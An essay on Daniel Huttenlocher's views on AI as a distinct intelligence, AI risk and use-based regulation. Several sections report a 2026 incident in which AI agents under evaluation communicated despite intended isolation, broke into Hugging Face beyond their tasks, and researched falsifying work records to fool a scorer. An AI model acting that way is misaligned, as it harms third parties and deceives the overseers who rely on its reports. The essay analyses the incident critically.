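# Daniel Huttenlocher's talks and interviews on AI risk, regulation and human understanding

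## Who Huttenlocher is and why he calls AI a different form of intelligence

Daniel Huttenlocher (born 1959) is an American computer scientist who has been the first dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since August 2019. He wrote *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021) with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In talks and interviews since then, he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) is a different form of intelligence from human intelligence. He bases most of his views about AI's risks, regulation and role in the workplace on that claim.

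*Dan Huttenlocher ponders our human future in an age of artificial intelligence* (Zewe, 2022) describes his father as a neurologist who studied brain development and his mother as a professor of cognitive psychology. Huttenlocher combined computer science with cognitive psychology at the University of Michigan, then took a master's degree (1984) and a doctorate (1988) at MIT, where he worked on speech recognition and on computer vision, which tries to make machines recognize what is in an image. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Daniel Huttenlocher* credits him with helping to create two methods still in wide use. Superpixel segmentation groups neighboring pixels into small regions that belong together. The other method compares two shapes by their Hausdorff distance. It finds the point on either shape that lies farthest from the other shape and uses that distance to measure the mismatch.

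Huttenlocher began teaching at Cornell University in 1988. He also spent twelve years as a scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and co-founded a financial technology company, according to de Wolff (2022), in *Ushering in a new era of computing*. In 2012 he became founding dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate school in New York City. The school rented space in a Google building, where he met Schmidt, who was already discussing AI with Kissinger. The three wrote an article for *The Atlantic* and then the book.

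His board seats affect how people read his views. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as a director since September 2016 and as chair of the board's security committee. He has also been a director of Corning, the glassmaker, since February 2015, and he sat on the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, from 2010 to 2022, though the lab's biography still lists him as chair of that board. Amazon rents out dozens of AI models to business customers and sells AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, so it has an interest in how governments regulate models. His opinions on regulation therefore need to be judged on their arguments. His skepticism about AI that works alone, however, does not help Amazon's sales. PYMNTS's *MIT’s Dean of Computing* (2025) reports that he told a business audience in April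 2025 that generative models make poor agents. That same week, Amazon launched a product for building more reliable agents.

### The talks and interviews

Huttenlocher's own statements are few, and the records of them vary in quality. At least two conversations are available online as complete transcripts. Stephen Goldsmith, a former deputy mayor of New York, interviewed him about AI in city government for *The Complicated Interplay*, a July 2023 episode of the podcast Data-Smart City Pod. In 2026 he spoke at EmTech AI, a conference of the magazine MIT Technology Review, and MIT hosts the transcript. Software produced the transcript and got his surname wrong, so the exact wording needs some caution, but his argument is clear enough.

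Summaries and extracts cover other occasions. The Computer History Museum's *What Is Real?* (2021) condenses a talk he gave with Schmidt in November 2021, mostly in paraphrase. Shah interviewed him without his co-authors a month later in *AI and Human Future with Dan Huttenlocher, MIT* (2021). The two MIT profiles, by Zewe in April 2022 and de Wolff in November 2022, contain short quotations. The April 2025 talk was a keynote at an MIT conference. The MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Keynote* (2025) has the video and a transcript behind a login, so the trade press is the publicly accessible source for what he said.

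Huttenlocher's busiest year seems to have been 2023, just after ChatGPT made AI a common topic, but apart from the podcast his appearances that year are thinly documented. The Economic Club of New York's *Daniel Huttenlocher* (2023), a page on his appearance there in May, links to a transcript, but only members can watch the video. MIT Technology Review's *Meeting the AI Moment* (2023), on his session at the EmTech Next conference in June, consists of a title and a two-sentence abstract. Later that month he appeared with Schmidt at the Aspen Ideas Festival. The public can watch the session in NBC News' *Tech leaders discuss A.I. ethics and regulation at Aspen Ideas Festival* (2023) or hear it as a podcast, Aspen Ideas to Go's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Everything* (2023). Little from the session is in print beyond a remark on regulation and a sentence in Aspen Ideas' *Wicked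 Problem* about how biased AI learns its bias from biased people. In December 2023 MIT released the policy briefs that set out his position on regulation. No talk or interview from 2024 has turned up.

### Faith, reason and a non-human intelligence

Huttenlocher first made his claim as a historical argument, in a talk that the Computer History Museum's editors paraphrased. By their account, he said that during the Age of Enlightenment people moved from understanding the world through faith to understanding it through both faith and reason, a shift that took a century. He said a non-human intelligence has now joined faith and reason. It shapes daily experience, above all on social media, and presents the world in ways that are foreign to people. He concluded that people urgently need a new type of understanding that includes philosophy and history. He returned to the idea a year later, when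 he suggested to de Wolff that computing was redefining reality as people experience it.

A social media feed is an example of what he means. A program chooses a few dozen posts out of many thousands by predicting what the user will look at or respond to. It bases those predictions on patterns it found in what users did before, rather than on a rule an engineer wrote.

The telescope and the newspaper also came between people and the world, so Huttenlocher has to justify placing AI beside faith and reason instead. There is a fairly good argument for doing so. An astronomer can work out from the laws of optics why a telescope produces the image it does, and a reader can ask an editor why a story ran, but neither method works in the same way for a learned system. In the museum's own examples, people had the result first and had to look for the reasons afterwards. Game-playing programs found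 new ways to play games that people had studied for two thousand years, and AI helped discover halicin, a drug meant for bacteria that resist other antibiotics.

The account is weaker on who does the shaping. A feed that keeps its users angry usually does so because a company designed it to maximize their attention, a point that also came up at the museum, with Facebook as the example. Part of what looks like a different form of intelligence is therefore a company using a new tool to make money. Huttenlocher said that evening that people have to audit the machines, which makes sense whether the influence comes from the machine or the company. But influencing what people believe does not make something a different kind of intelligence. To show that AI is one, he needs an argument about how machines think, and he gave one in 2026.

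### The argument of 2026

At EmTech AI, the interviewer asked Huttenlocher what he would change in the book after five years. He said he would change "very little" and would mainly add examples. He and his co-authors had finished it in the days of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and only the paperback's foreword touched on ChatGPT. He said it had since become hard not to see AI as having a humanlike intelligence, which made the book's warning more useful.

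A thesis of this sort is easier to keep for five years than a forecast. If a model does something strange, that is an example of a foreign intelligence at work; if it does something convincingly human, that is an example of how easily people mistake it for one of themselves. Huttenlocher did not name a result that would have changed his mind. Everything therefore depends on the reasoning behind the thesis, which in the MIT transcript runs roughly as follows:

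1. Machines learn differently from people. People draw their judgment from human experience, while machine learning systems get their abilities from training and end up with "different forms of ability to reason".
2. A machine can appear to follow moral judgment without having it.
3. Living in a simulation of reality is not the same as living in reality. People decide in the knowledge of what a choice will do to themselves, their families and their coworkers, and non-human actors have nothing of the kind.
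4. People and machines are therefore not interchangeable, and it is a mistake to force either into the place of the other.

He called the difference inherent rather than a feature of today's models, and expected it to last forever. A year earlier, he had doubted that AI "ever will deliver human reasoning", PYMNTS reported.

It is hard to dispute that machines learn differently from people, and as Huttenlocher describes it, the difference is growing. Developers now train their systems less on what people do and more on other material. Copies of a system play against each other or judge each other's work, and some systems learn from recordings that no person has interpreted, such as the sound of factory machinery that is about to fail. He added that human eyes and ears have different strengths and limits from cameras and microphones.

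The claim that different learning leads to a permanent difference in ability is much less secure. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their eyes separately, and both ended up with a lens that projects an image onto a retina. Their flaws differ, though, since only the vertebrate eye has a blind spot. If machines are like that, they will match people at many tasks and still make mistakes that no person would. That difference would matter to anybody who relies on them, but engineers can reduce it, so it doesn't support the word "forever".

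Huttenlocher's own remarks show why observations of current models cannot support a claim about all future ones. In April 2025 he called generative models "not so great at being agents" and said they were hard to make reliable with the training techniques of the time. At EmTech AI in 2026 he described teams of six good engineers who used AI coding tools to do in a few weeks what might have taken fifty people six months or a year. The two remarks are consistent, because he had limited the first to current techniques, but the weakness he observed in one generation of models had shrunk a great deal by the next.

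Training may also come to look more like experience. Huttenlocher told the 2025 audience that robotics was getting real results by training systems on actions as well as observations. A machine that acts and learns from what happens next has something closer to a history of its own than a machine that has only processed text. He could reply that such a machine still does not grow up among people or depend on them. That may be right, but it concerns how machines exist in the world and would be true however they learned.

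**The appearance of moral judgment.** This premise raises a practical worry, because two agents can behave alike in every ordinary case and still act differently in a rare one. Huttenlocher saw the danger in "high exigency" situations, where a great deal depends on a quick decision. He had made a similar point on the Data-Smart City Pod in 2023, when he called algorithms fragile because they lack people's judgment, intuition and empathy. Understood this way, the premise can be tested by giving people and machines the same unusual and urgent cases and comparing what they do.

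He cited no such comparison. His evidence in 2026 was that doctors have been slow to bring AI into clinics and that good software still depends on human judgment. But doctors may be slow only because their profession is, as he said, conservative about change, and most of the judgment a software project needs is not moral. People also fail in emergencies, and some people, as he granted, are amoral. An amoral bookkeeper who never breaks a rule can still be good at the job. For jobs like that, the appearance of moral judgment may be enough if it is dependable.

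Of Huttenlocher's arguments, his comparison of simulation with reality comes closest to assuming what he has to prove. Taken literally, it does not help him, because a trainee pilot in a flight simulator exercises real judgment without flying anything, and a person who spent a whole life inside a simulation would still be reasoning. If he means that AI is itself a simulation of thinking, he is stating his conclusion without arguing for it. A computer model of a storm produces no rain, but a computer model of an adding machine does add. The two sides disagree about which of these judgment resembles, and his appeal to what "many of us believe" does not settle it.

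The example of the trainee pilot suggests a better reading. Trainees know they cannot die in the simulator, and may take chances there that no one would take in the air. On this reading, a machine likewise has nothing to lose when it makes a decision. This fits the rest of what Huttenlocher told the interviewer, which was about consequences for oneself, loved ones and coworkers.

Functionalists would not accept even that. These philosophers define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behavior it leads to. On their view, what a system is made of is irrelevant, so an octopus can be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from a human's. Suppose a machine keeps track of what a treatment will do to a patient and the patient's family, weighs those effects as a good doctor would, and continues to do so even when the case is unusual and nobody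 is checking. A functionalist would say that the machine has the doctor's judgment. It is also not obvious that judgment needs a personal stake, since courts remove judges from cases in which they have one because it can distort their decisions.

Huttenlocher conceded at EmTech AI that the matter "becomes a philosophical debate", and he did not pursue it. He could answer in two ways. One is to accept the functionalist's test and deny that any current machine passes it. A person's judgment shows over years, in kept promises and in friendships damaged by bad decisions, and a sensible reply on a screen shows only a small part of this. This answer is plausible and fits his remark that people's thinking involves a whole network of other people. But a later machine might pass the test, so he would have to give up the claim that the difference is inherent.

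The other answer is that machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. In 2023 he told Goldsmith that city employees are responsible to the public they serve and that nobody is close to being able to delegate such responsibility to AI. Schmidt had asked more bluntly at the museum who goes to prison if a machine makes a mistake. Making machines more capable would not remove this difficulty, so the answer could last as long as present laws and customs do. But it concerns how societies assign responsibility, and it would apply even to a machine that was exactly as intelligent as a person, in exactly the same way.

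Even if Huttenlocher is right that people and AI are not interchangeable, that conclusion would protect fewer jobs than it seems to, because employers hand over work one task at a time, and a tool can take over a task without resembling a person. He accepts this for programming. He told the EmTech audience that people who trained mainly to write code now have a "less good career path", while this is a golden age for those who can design large systems. His argument is a reason to ask whether each job needs the things that machines lack, and some jobs do not.

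## How serious he thinks the risks are, and where he differs from Kissinger and Schmidt

Huttenlocher has not published an overall estimate of how dangerous AI is, and he seems to doubt that one would mean much. He said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2023, in a remark reprinted by MIT News, that risks and rewards tend to depend on the domain and are hard to judge for the technology as a whole. He has instead talked about particular harms, taking most of them seriously and attributing nearly all of them to people.

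### The harms he describes

In an earlier interview with Somers, *MIT’s computing dean on leadership and ethics in the AI era*, he explained the idea behind his Aspen remark about biased people. If a company trains an algorithm on the decisions of prejudiced employees, it will build their prejudice into its software. But he also thought a bank could do better with an algorithm than without one, because keeping many thousands of employees from discriminating is harder than training one system properly. On the Data-Smart City Pod, he said that prosecutors and judges need to be checked for bias just as algorithms do.

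The bank example holds up fairly well. A bank can run the same loan application through an algorithm twice, changing only the applicant's race, which is difficult to do with a loan officer who remembers the first application. The risk is that a bad algorithm turns people down at every branch, whereas loan officers differ from one another. Bias also doesn't always start with biased people. A diagnostic system can do badly for a group of patients because its training data included few of them, and inspecting the doctors would not reveal the fault.

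Huttenlocher blamed misinformation entirely on people. Around the time the book came out, Thought Economics asked him how people could adapt to AI that might fool them. He replied, "AI itself is not trying to fool anybody- it's always a human being." He proposed using cryptographic signatures. A speaker signs a statement with a secret key, and anybody can use the matching public key to check that the statement came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it. He said that a language model, however well it imitated a person, would not have that person's certificate.

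Signatures would help against a forged speech by a president. They would help less against an anonymous rumor, which nobody expects to be signed, and not at all against a politician who signs a lie. Huttenlocher also worried that people might come to treat AI as an oracle, "another type of God". Signatures do not address that worry, because it can happen without any forgery.

He was calmer about jobs. In July 2023 he told Goldsmith that AI replacing people was not "the operational thing at the moment", though it was something to worry about in the medium and long term. He had given Somers an example from before AI. Without planning software, he guessed, a modern factory would produce about a tenth of what it does, because human managers could not keep up with the flow of materials. Yet few planners lost their jobs to the software, since factories had never employed many of them and owners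 used it to produce more.

That works where customers will buy the extra output. A city office that handles a fixed number of permits might use the same gain to cut staff. By 2026, after about three years, the medium-term effects had already reached some programmers, and Huttenlocher sounded less relaxed. He said of the growing gap between people who write code and people who design systems that "it's going to happen everywhere".

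His strongest warning about misuse concerned cyberattacks. He told Thought Economics that AI could help attackers reach their goals in ways that human strategists would not expect, and that small groups with few resources could cause large disruption. He said societies had come to depend on global networks that nobody had designed to be relied on so heavily.

### Social media as the warning

Huttenlocher told Goldsmith that he sees AI as amplifying the work people do, which is a problem if it amplifies the bad instead of the good. He gave social media as an example of a technology that amplified the bad. He recalled great excitement in its early days that it would "democratize and empower the disenfranchised", but most people no longer see it that way. He told Somers that it had made society better connected but less pleasant. Huttenlocher had studied social media himself. Zewe describes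 research he and his colleagues did on LiveJournal, a networking site popular in the early 2000s, which found that people's tendency to join an online community depended on how many friends they had in it and on how those friends were connected to one another.

He concluded from this history that developers and users should think about a technology's harms from the start, while still pursuing its benefits. The comparison fits bias and misinformation well, because both spread as more people use a system and both come with things people want to keep, such as faster loan decisions or contact with old friends.

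But people can think about harms early and still not know which ones to look for. Schmidt, who ran Google during those years, admitted in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us* that he had been "very naïve". He had not foreseen that governments would use the internet to interfere in elections, or that algorithms would make people addicted. A second difficulty is that social media did its damage slowly, so countries can still argue about what to do, while an AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be over in an afternoon. People who take social media as the model will tend to expect harms that leave time for correction.

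### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Huttenlocher has said little about harm on the scale of a whole society, and most of what he has said concerns conflict. Besides his warning about cyberattacks, he observed at the Computer History Museum that new technology had invalidated diplomatic and military assumptions in the First World War. He also published an article in *The Atlantic* with Kissinger and Schmidt. Defense One listed it with the summary that AI "may destabilize everything from nuclear détente to human friendships", though editors often write such summaries, so the wording may not be his.

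He has said almost nothing about loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that no person intended and that people cannot readily stop. He remarked to Thought Economics that people had been worrying about humanoid robots from science fiction while AI was already making tens of billions of decisions a day about what they see. At EmTech AI in 2026 he thought people were too worried about some things and not worried enough about others. Asked which challenges deserved more attention, he talked about getting people and machines to work together. The conversation lasted less than half an hour and was mostly about work, so his answer doesn't establish his view on human extinction.

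In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Huttenlocher mentions neither in his published interviews, so it is unclear from them whether he signed. He could have declined to sign and still be very worried, because he might have thought a pause unworkable or a single sentence too short.

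### Are people the thing to fear?

The podcast page for the 2023 Aspen session opens with the line "You should be afraid of people, not A.I." Aspen Ideas did not say whether the speaker was Huttenlocher, Schmidt or the moderator, the biographer Walter Isaacson, but the idea is close to Huttenlocher's own remark about who does the fooling.

The reasoning is that people decide which AI systems to build, what data to train them on, what goals to give them and where to use them. Behind any harm is a human choice that could have gone differently, so prevention should start with that choice. This reasoning works well for a forged video or a cyberattack ordered by a government. It also means a company can't blame its software for what its managers decided.

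The hardest case for this argument came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any user asking them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, and they attacked even though they recognized that doing so was outside their assigned tasks.

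The Aspen line continues "The bad actors are us", but nobody at OpenAI was a bad actor in the sense of wanting the break-in. A defender of the argument could still blame people, because the test's developers had unknowingly included impossible tasks and OpenAI had failed to keep the agents apart. These were ordinary engineering mistakes, though, and if "people" covers everyone who makes one, the advice to fear people and not AI no longer helps anyone decide what to watch for. A company that watched only for malicious users would have missed the attack completely.

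The case is also awkward for Huttenlocher's own remark. METR found that the agents did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their work, because they believed an automated scorer would check them, and that they succeeded on a small scale. No human had decided to falsify the records, though one may doubt that a machine can try to fool anybody in the full sense of the word. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents besides the break-in, across all the major AI companies.

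Part of the argument still holds, because OpenAI is answerable for what its agents did, and better-designed tests would have removed much of the reason for the attack. Huttenlocher's warning about cyberattacks fits these events better than his remark about fooling, because he recognized that a machine might pursue a goal people had set in ways they would not expect. But he was imagining a goal chosen by an attacker, and in July 2026 the goal was to pass a test. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident.

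### His forecast of slow impact

In the same July 2023 podcast, Huttenlocher said that people tend to overestimate the short-term impact of a big change in technology and underestimate its impact in the medium and longer term. He thought the internet had taken at least 15 years from about 1993 to have a broad effect, and for AI he was looking at a "10, 15, 20 year timeframe". He expected the technology itself to keep evolving very quickly over the next three to five years, but thought the change it brought about would be slow.

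Somers's article illustrates why such a gap might exist. When factories first got electricity, their owners removed the waterwheels but kept the old floor layouts and pulleys. The large gains came only after someone rearranged the factory.

The first half of his rule has held up poorly as a claim about what AI systems can do. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. A review by the research group Epoch AI of a survey about 2025 was more favorable to the forecasters. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result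 was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Neither review suggests that people generally expected too much.

But Huttenlocher's forecast was about impact, and the evidence on that is more mixed. People took up the technology far faster than his comparison with the internet would suggest. According to Aspen Ideas, generative AI already had more than 100 million users by the time of the 2023 session. Most people needed cables and home computers before they could use the internet, but they can use a chatbot on a phone they already own.

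AI can gain many users before it changes how a hospital or a city government works. In 2026 Huttenlocher said that AI had "completely transformed the way people code" but that medicine was only starting to bring it into clinics. Software has therefore changed much sooner than the ten years he forecast, while medicine may still take that long. It is too early to call his forecast wrong for the economy as a whole, because the period he gave ends between 2033 and 2043. But he was more accurate about his own field in 2022, when he told Zewe that computing research now finds practical uses "almost overnight".

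### Kissinger and Schmidt

Zewe reports that Huttenlocher and Schmidt sometimes argued about the promises and perils of AI when they first knew each other, but does not say what any argument was about. The published remarks from their Aspen session contain no disagreement between them. Any differences therefore have to be found by comparing what each man said separately, and on many points they said nearly the same thing. Huttenlocher wanted freedom of speech "for humans, not machines", and Schmidt told GZERO Media that he was against "free speech for robots". Both used social media as their main cautionary example. Fortune (2023) quoted Schmidt in April as saying that the industry faced "a reckoning" over how to make sure that AI helps and does not harm, and he cited social media there.

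Huttenlocher and Schmidt differ, mainly in emphasis, over what machines may become. Schmidt told GZERO Media that AI would reach "near human level intelligence within a few decades", adding that near human did not mean the same as human. He was speaking for their book, so Huttenlocher had endorsed that forecast too. But in PBS's *Eric Schmidt* (2022), Schmidt also imagined a general intelligence that sets its own objectives, and asked "where does it want to go?" When Huttenlocher speaks of a machine's objective, he means one that a person has designed. He has not denied that machines could one day choose their own objectives, but he leaves out that possibility, which is the one under which it would make least sense to fear only people.

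Although Schmidt was the more worried of the two in some respects, he told PBS that he was "not too worried" about machines that race out of control, because so many people and detection systems would be watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another for days, so effective monitoring cannot be taken for granted.

In 2024 Kissinger and Schmidt published another book, *Genesis*, with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. Huttenlocher was not a co-author, but that is not evidence about his opinions. In SRI's *Eric Schmidt on the future of AI*, a talk that drew on the book, Schmidt asked what it means to work with an intelligence "higher than ours in some areas" and lower in others. Huttenlocher prefers to call human and artificial intelligence different rather than rank them.

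The difference in emphasis is greatest on war. Schmidt, who had chaired a commission on AI and national security for the US Congress, described the dangers in detail. He feared that a country would let an AI system decide to start a war because people could not keep up, and he told PBS that the speed of such a conflict threatened the whole doctrine of deterrence. At the Computer History Museum, he said that countries used to boast of their nuclear weapons, which gave others a reason to negotiate, but would keep dangerous software secret. He expected governments to guard the most powerful AI systems like plutonium plants, partly so that nobody could ask one for a drug that would kill a million people. Huttenlocher's remark about the First World War suggests a similar concern, but he did not develop it.

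In these interviews, Kissinger's opinions on AI come mostly through Schmidt. Schmidt said Kissinger thought the arrival of AI was as significant as the passage from an age of faith to an age of reason, a comparison Huttenlocher also makes. He recalled that physicists had worked out nuclear deterrence in the 1950s with historians, economists and social scientists, and Schmidt wanted a similar effort for AI "before something bad happens". PBS played a 1975 clip in which Kissinger said that a world of nuclear superpowers required "a more complicated foreign policy". Huttenlocher also wanted to bring the disciplines together. He told Zewe that neither engineers nor humanists should look at these problems alone, but he was thinking more of university research and teaching than of arms control.

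All three thought the matter urgent, but in different ways. Zewe found that Huttenlocher felt pressed by how fast universities had to adapt. Schmidt wanted governments to act, and in Axios' *AI+* (2023) he called for an international body of experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) reports that in October 2023, three months after Huttenlocher's forecast of 10 to 20 years, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that everybody needed to understand "how fast this is going to change". His warning and Huttenlocher's forecast suggest different speeds of change, but they are compatible if the technology changes quickly and institutions do not.

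Huttenlocher and Schmidt come closest to open conflict over jobs, where Schmidt was the more optimistic. He told PBS in 2022 that for at least the next 30 years there would be too few people to fill the available jobs, mainly because rich countries were having fewer children and admitting too few immigrants, though he said people would need retraining. Huttenlocher's warning a year later about jobs in the medium and long term is hard to reconcile with that forecast.

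## Regulating AI by what it is used for

Huttenlocher thinks AI's risks depend on the domain, and he wants most of its rules to as well. Use-based regulation regulates what people use an AI system for, such as lending or diagnosis, rather than the model itself. He described the idea in a December 2023 article from MIT's news office, published when the university released policy briefs he had helped steer. The United States already governs many high-risk activities, he said, so "let's start with things where human activity is already being regulated". He called this the practical approach but also said, "We're not saying that's sufficient."

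Huttenlocher argues for starting with activities that are already regulated, such as medicine, finance and driving. Courts and legislatures have spent decades working out which activities are dangerous enough to need rules, so a country that starts there will cover many serious uses of AI before it has agreed on rules for AI in general.

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023), the main brief, gives the details. Huttenlocher wrote it with Asu Ozdaglar, then deputy dean of his college, and David Goldston, then director of MIT's Washington office. Thirteen other academics advised them. The brief shows what Huttenlocher was willing to endorse, but the article is a better guide to his own emphasis.

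### What the brief proposes

The basic rule is that if the law regulates an activity done without AI, it should also regulate that activity done with AI, through the same agency. This applies to governments too, for example when they set bail. One aim is to stop companies from using AI to get around the law. MIT's article gives the example of impersonating a doctor, which is already illegal. Using software that poses as a doctor to prescribe medicine would also be illegal.

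This works best for rules about results. A ban on racial discrimination in lending makes sense whether a loan officer or an algorithm turns the applicant down. Rules about qualifications are harder to apply to AI. A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who can answer those questions can usually do the rest. A machine might pass the exam and then make a mistake no doctor would make, as one would expect if Huttenlocher is right that AI is a different form of intelligence. The brief allows regulators to consider differences between AI and people, but its examples are abilities that AI has and people lack, such as finding patterns in data.

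An AI system's provider would have to state what the system is for before anyone uses it. The statement would show which regulator is responsible and what customers can expect. Agencies could prescribe how to write these statements, or courts could decide case by case what counts as adequate. Huttenlocher and colleagues thought relying on courts would be more flexible, but only if customers are strong enough to make demands on providers and can enforce their contracts.

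**Audits.** An auditor needs to know what to look for, such as bias or misinformation, and which data to use. Testing a hiring system before launch can mislead, because the real applicants may differ from the ones in the test. Auditing it afterwards may require confidential records. Since companies can manipulate audits to hide problems, the brief calls for public auditing standards. A nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies, could set these standards. Courts could also treat a company more harshly if an unaudited system failed.

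Some laws apply only to people who acted intentionally or knowingly. The brief notes in a parenthesis that AI "does not currently have intention", although its developers and users may, but it doesn't discuss the problem further. That is enough for cases where a person uses AI to commit fraud, but not for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which no person intended. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the attack under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Much of that law concerns people who act "knowingly", so a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts.

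**General-purpose models.** No company can list everything people will do with a model like GPT-4. The government could instead require the provider to declare whether certain uses, such as giving medical advice, are intended, and to add guardrails against unintended ones. It could also require providers to pilot new models before releasing them widely and to monitor how people use them afterward, much as drug companies track the effects of their products. These duties fall on the companies that make models, so the brief departs somewhat from its starting point of regulating AI by use. It also recommends rules that go beyond those for people where AI makes a harm much easier to commit, as with deepfakes and surveillance. Ozdaglar called these "human plus" issues.

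Under the brief's proposal, a new federal agency would handle only problems that existing regulators and audits cannot, and its scope would be as narrow as possible. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, would keep its authority over AI that helps with diagnosis. A self-regulatory organization might do much of the detailed work. It would be modeled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

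Huttenlocher was more definite about this last idea when he spoke for himself. He told MIT's news office that a government considering new agencies "should really look at this SRO structure", because interactions between people and machines are complex and regulators must be responsive. He said this would not mean "handing over the keys to the store", because the government would charter and oversee the body.

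An industry body can hire people who know the technology and can change its rules faster than Congress can. But it can also write rules that suit its biggest members, one of which might well be Amazon, where Huttenlocher is a director. FINRA has power over brokers largely because brokers who deal with the public have to join, and the brief does not settle whether AI companies would have to join an equivalent body. Google has proposed a similar arrangement, in which existing law would cover applications and an industry-backed organization under federal oversight would cover the most advanced models. But that organization would verify voluntary audits, so a company with something to hide could decline to be audited.

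### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Suppose a clinic buys a program that reads a patient's records and suggests a diagnosis. The small company that sells the program built it on another company's general-purpose model. A patient comes in with chest pain. The program leaves an abnormal blood test out of its summary and suggests a strained muscle, and the doctor sends the patient home with an undiagnosed blood clot in the lung.

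The first step is to find the existing rule that applies. Diagnosis is already regulated when a doctor does it alone, so under the brief's proposals the same standards would apply when a doctor uses AI. The FDA would oversee the program as a diagnostic aid, and no special law on language models would be needed to identify this as a medical case.

The brief next covers the AI stack, the layers that make up the finished product. It would give each layer different duties and a different share of the blame. These are recommendations, not current American law.

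| Layer | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Declares whether medical advice is an intended use, and guards against it if not | Shares responsibility if the model did not perform as promised; may face heavier liability for a foreseeable use it neither prevented nor warned about |
| Product company | States the program's purpose; asks how the model handles diagnosis and seeks an enforceable guarantee | Responsible in most cases |
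| Clinic | Learns the program's proper uses and limits | Shares responsibility for how the program operates; bears the blame itself if its use was clearly irresponsible |

In this case the clinic used the program as intended, so the claim goes first to the product company. If the model company had guaranteed that its model would summarize medical records accurately, it should share the cost. If the model company had promised nothing, the product company would probably bear more of the cost, because it chose to build a medical product on a model without a guarantee. Small print ruling out medical use would not protect the model company, because the brief rejects warnings that users are unlikely to read. If the product company had used a free open-source model, it would have to take responsibility for that component itself.

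Now suppose the product company had said that the program was only for adults, and the clinic used it on a child. Huttenlocher and colleagues call this kind of misuse a "fork in the toaster", because nobody blames the manufacturer when someone sticks a fork in a toaster. To escape liability, the product company would have to show both that the clinic should have known better and that the company itself could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse. The second would be hard to show, because anyone could foresee that a clinic might try the program on a child, and the software could have checked the patient's age. This strict test is good for patients and gives companies a reason to build guardrails, but it may also keep small companies out of medicine.

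The scheme depends heavily on contracts, and a start-up with ten employees is in a poor position to demand guarantees from one of the world's largest technology companies. The brief acknowledges that its plan requires a legal environment in which customers can demand and enforce guarantees, but it does not explain how to create one. It also makes both the provider and the user of a finished product responsible without saying how to divide the damages between them. And the patient would still need to find out which layer left out the blood test, although the brief concedes that no AI system can yet explain accurately and understandably how it reached a result.

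### Values and the technological race

The brief's first objective is to maintain American leadership in AI. Huttenlocher expressed a similar concern when he spoke of "a delicate balance" between making sure that "our values are encoded in these technologies" and constraining them so much that "we lose the technological race" to countries that do not hold those values. Thought Economics reproduces this remark without a date, but it most likely comes from his interview with Shah, which the site published on December 22, 2021, almost two years before the brief.

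The remark assumes that rules slow a country down. Some rules do so more than others, even among those in the brief. Labeling deepfakes would take a developer very little time, while a pilot for every new general-purpose model could take months. Rules can also speed up adoption. A hospital that knows who will pay for a mistake has less reason to put off buying an AI product, and according to the brief, unclear law leaves everyone in a "caveat emptor", or buyer-beware, situation.

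A country that wins the AI race by leaving its values out of the technology loses part of what it was racing to protect. Huttenlocher evidently saw this, since he wanted both to win and to keep those values, but he did not say how to choose when a rule protects a value and also delays a model. Use-based regulation postpones some of these choices, because most of the rules don't apply until someone has a product to sell.

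### Dangers that exist before any use

That delay is also the main objection to the approach. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, argued in July 2023 that the most advanced models need dedicated guardrails on top of the rules for each sector. It reasoned that such models develop new capabilities unpredictably, are hard to make reliably safe and are likely to spread quickly. A developer may discover only after training that a model can plan an attack on a power grid. If someone steals the model at that point, the harm can begin before the developer has stated a purpose for it or any regulator has a product to inspect.

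Huttenlocher can reply that he never called existing regulation sufficient, and that the brief provides for pilots, monitoring and perhaps a new agency. But pilots take place when a company is preparing to release a model, and monitoring covers how people use it, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. After such an attack, the brief would apply existing law as far as possible, because hacking is illegal for people. But it has no rule for how securely a company must isolate a model it is still testing.

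The European Union went further in regulating developers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, whatever the models are used for. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

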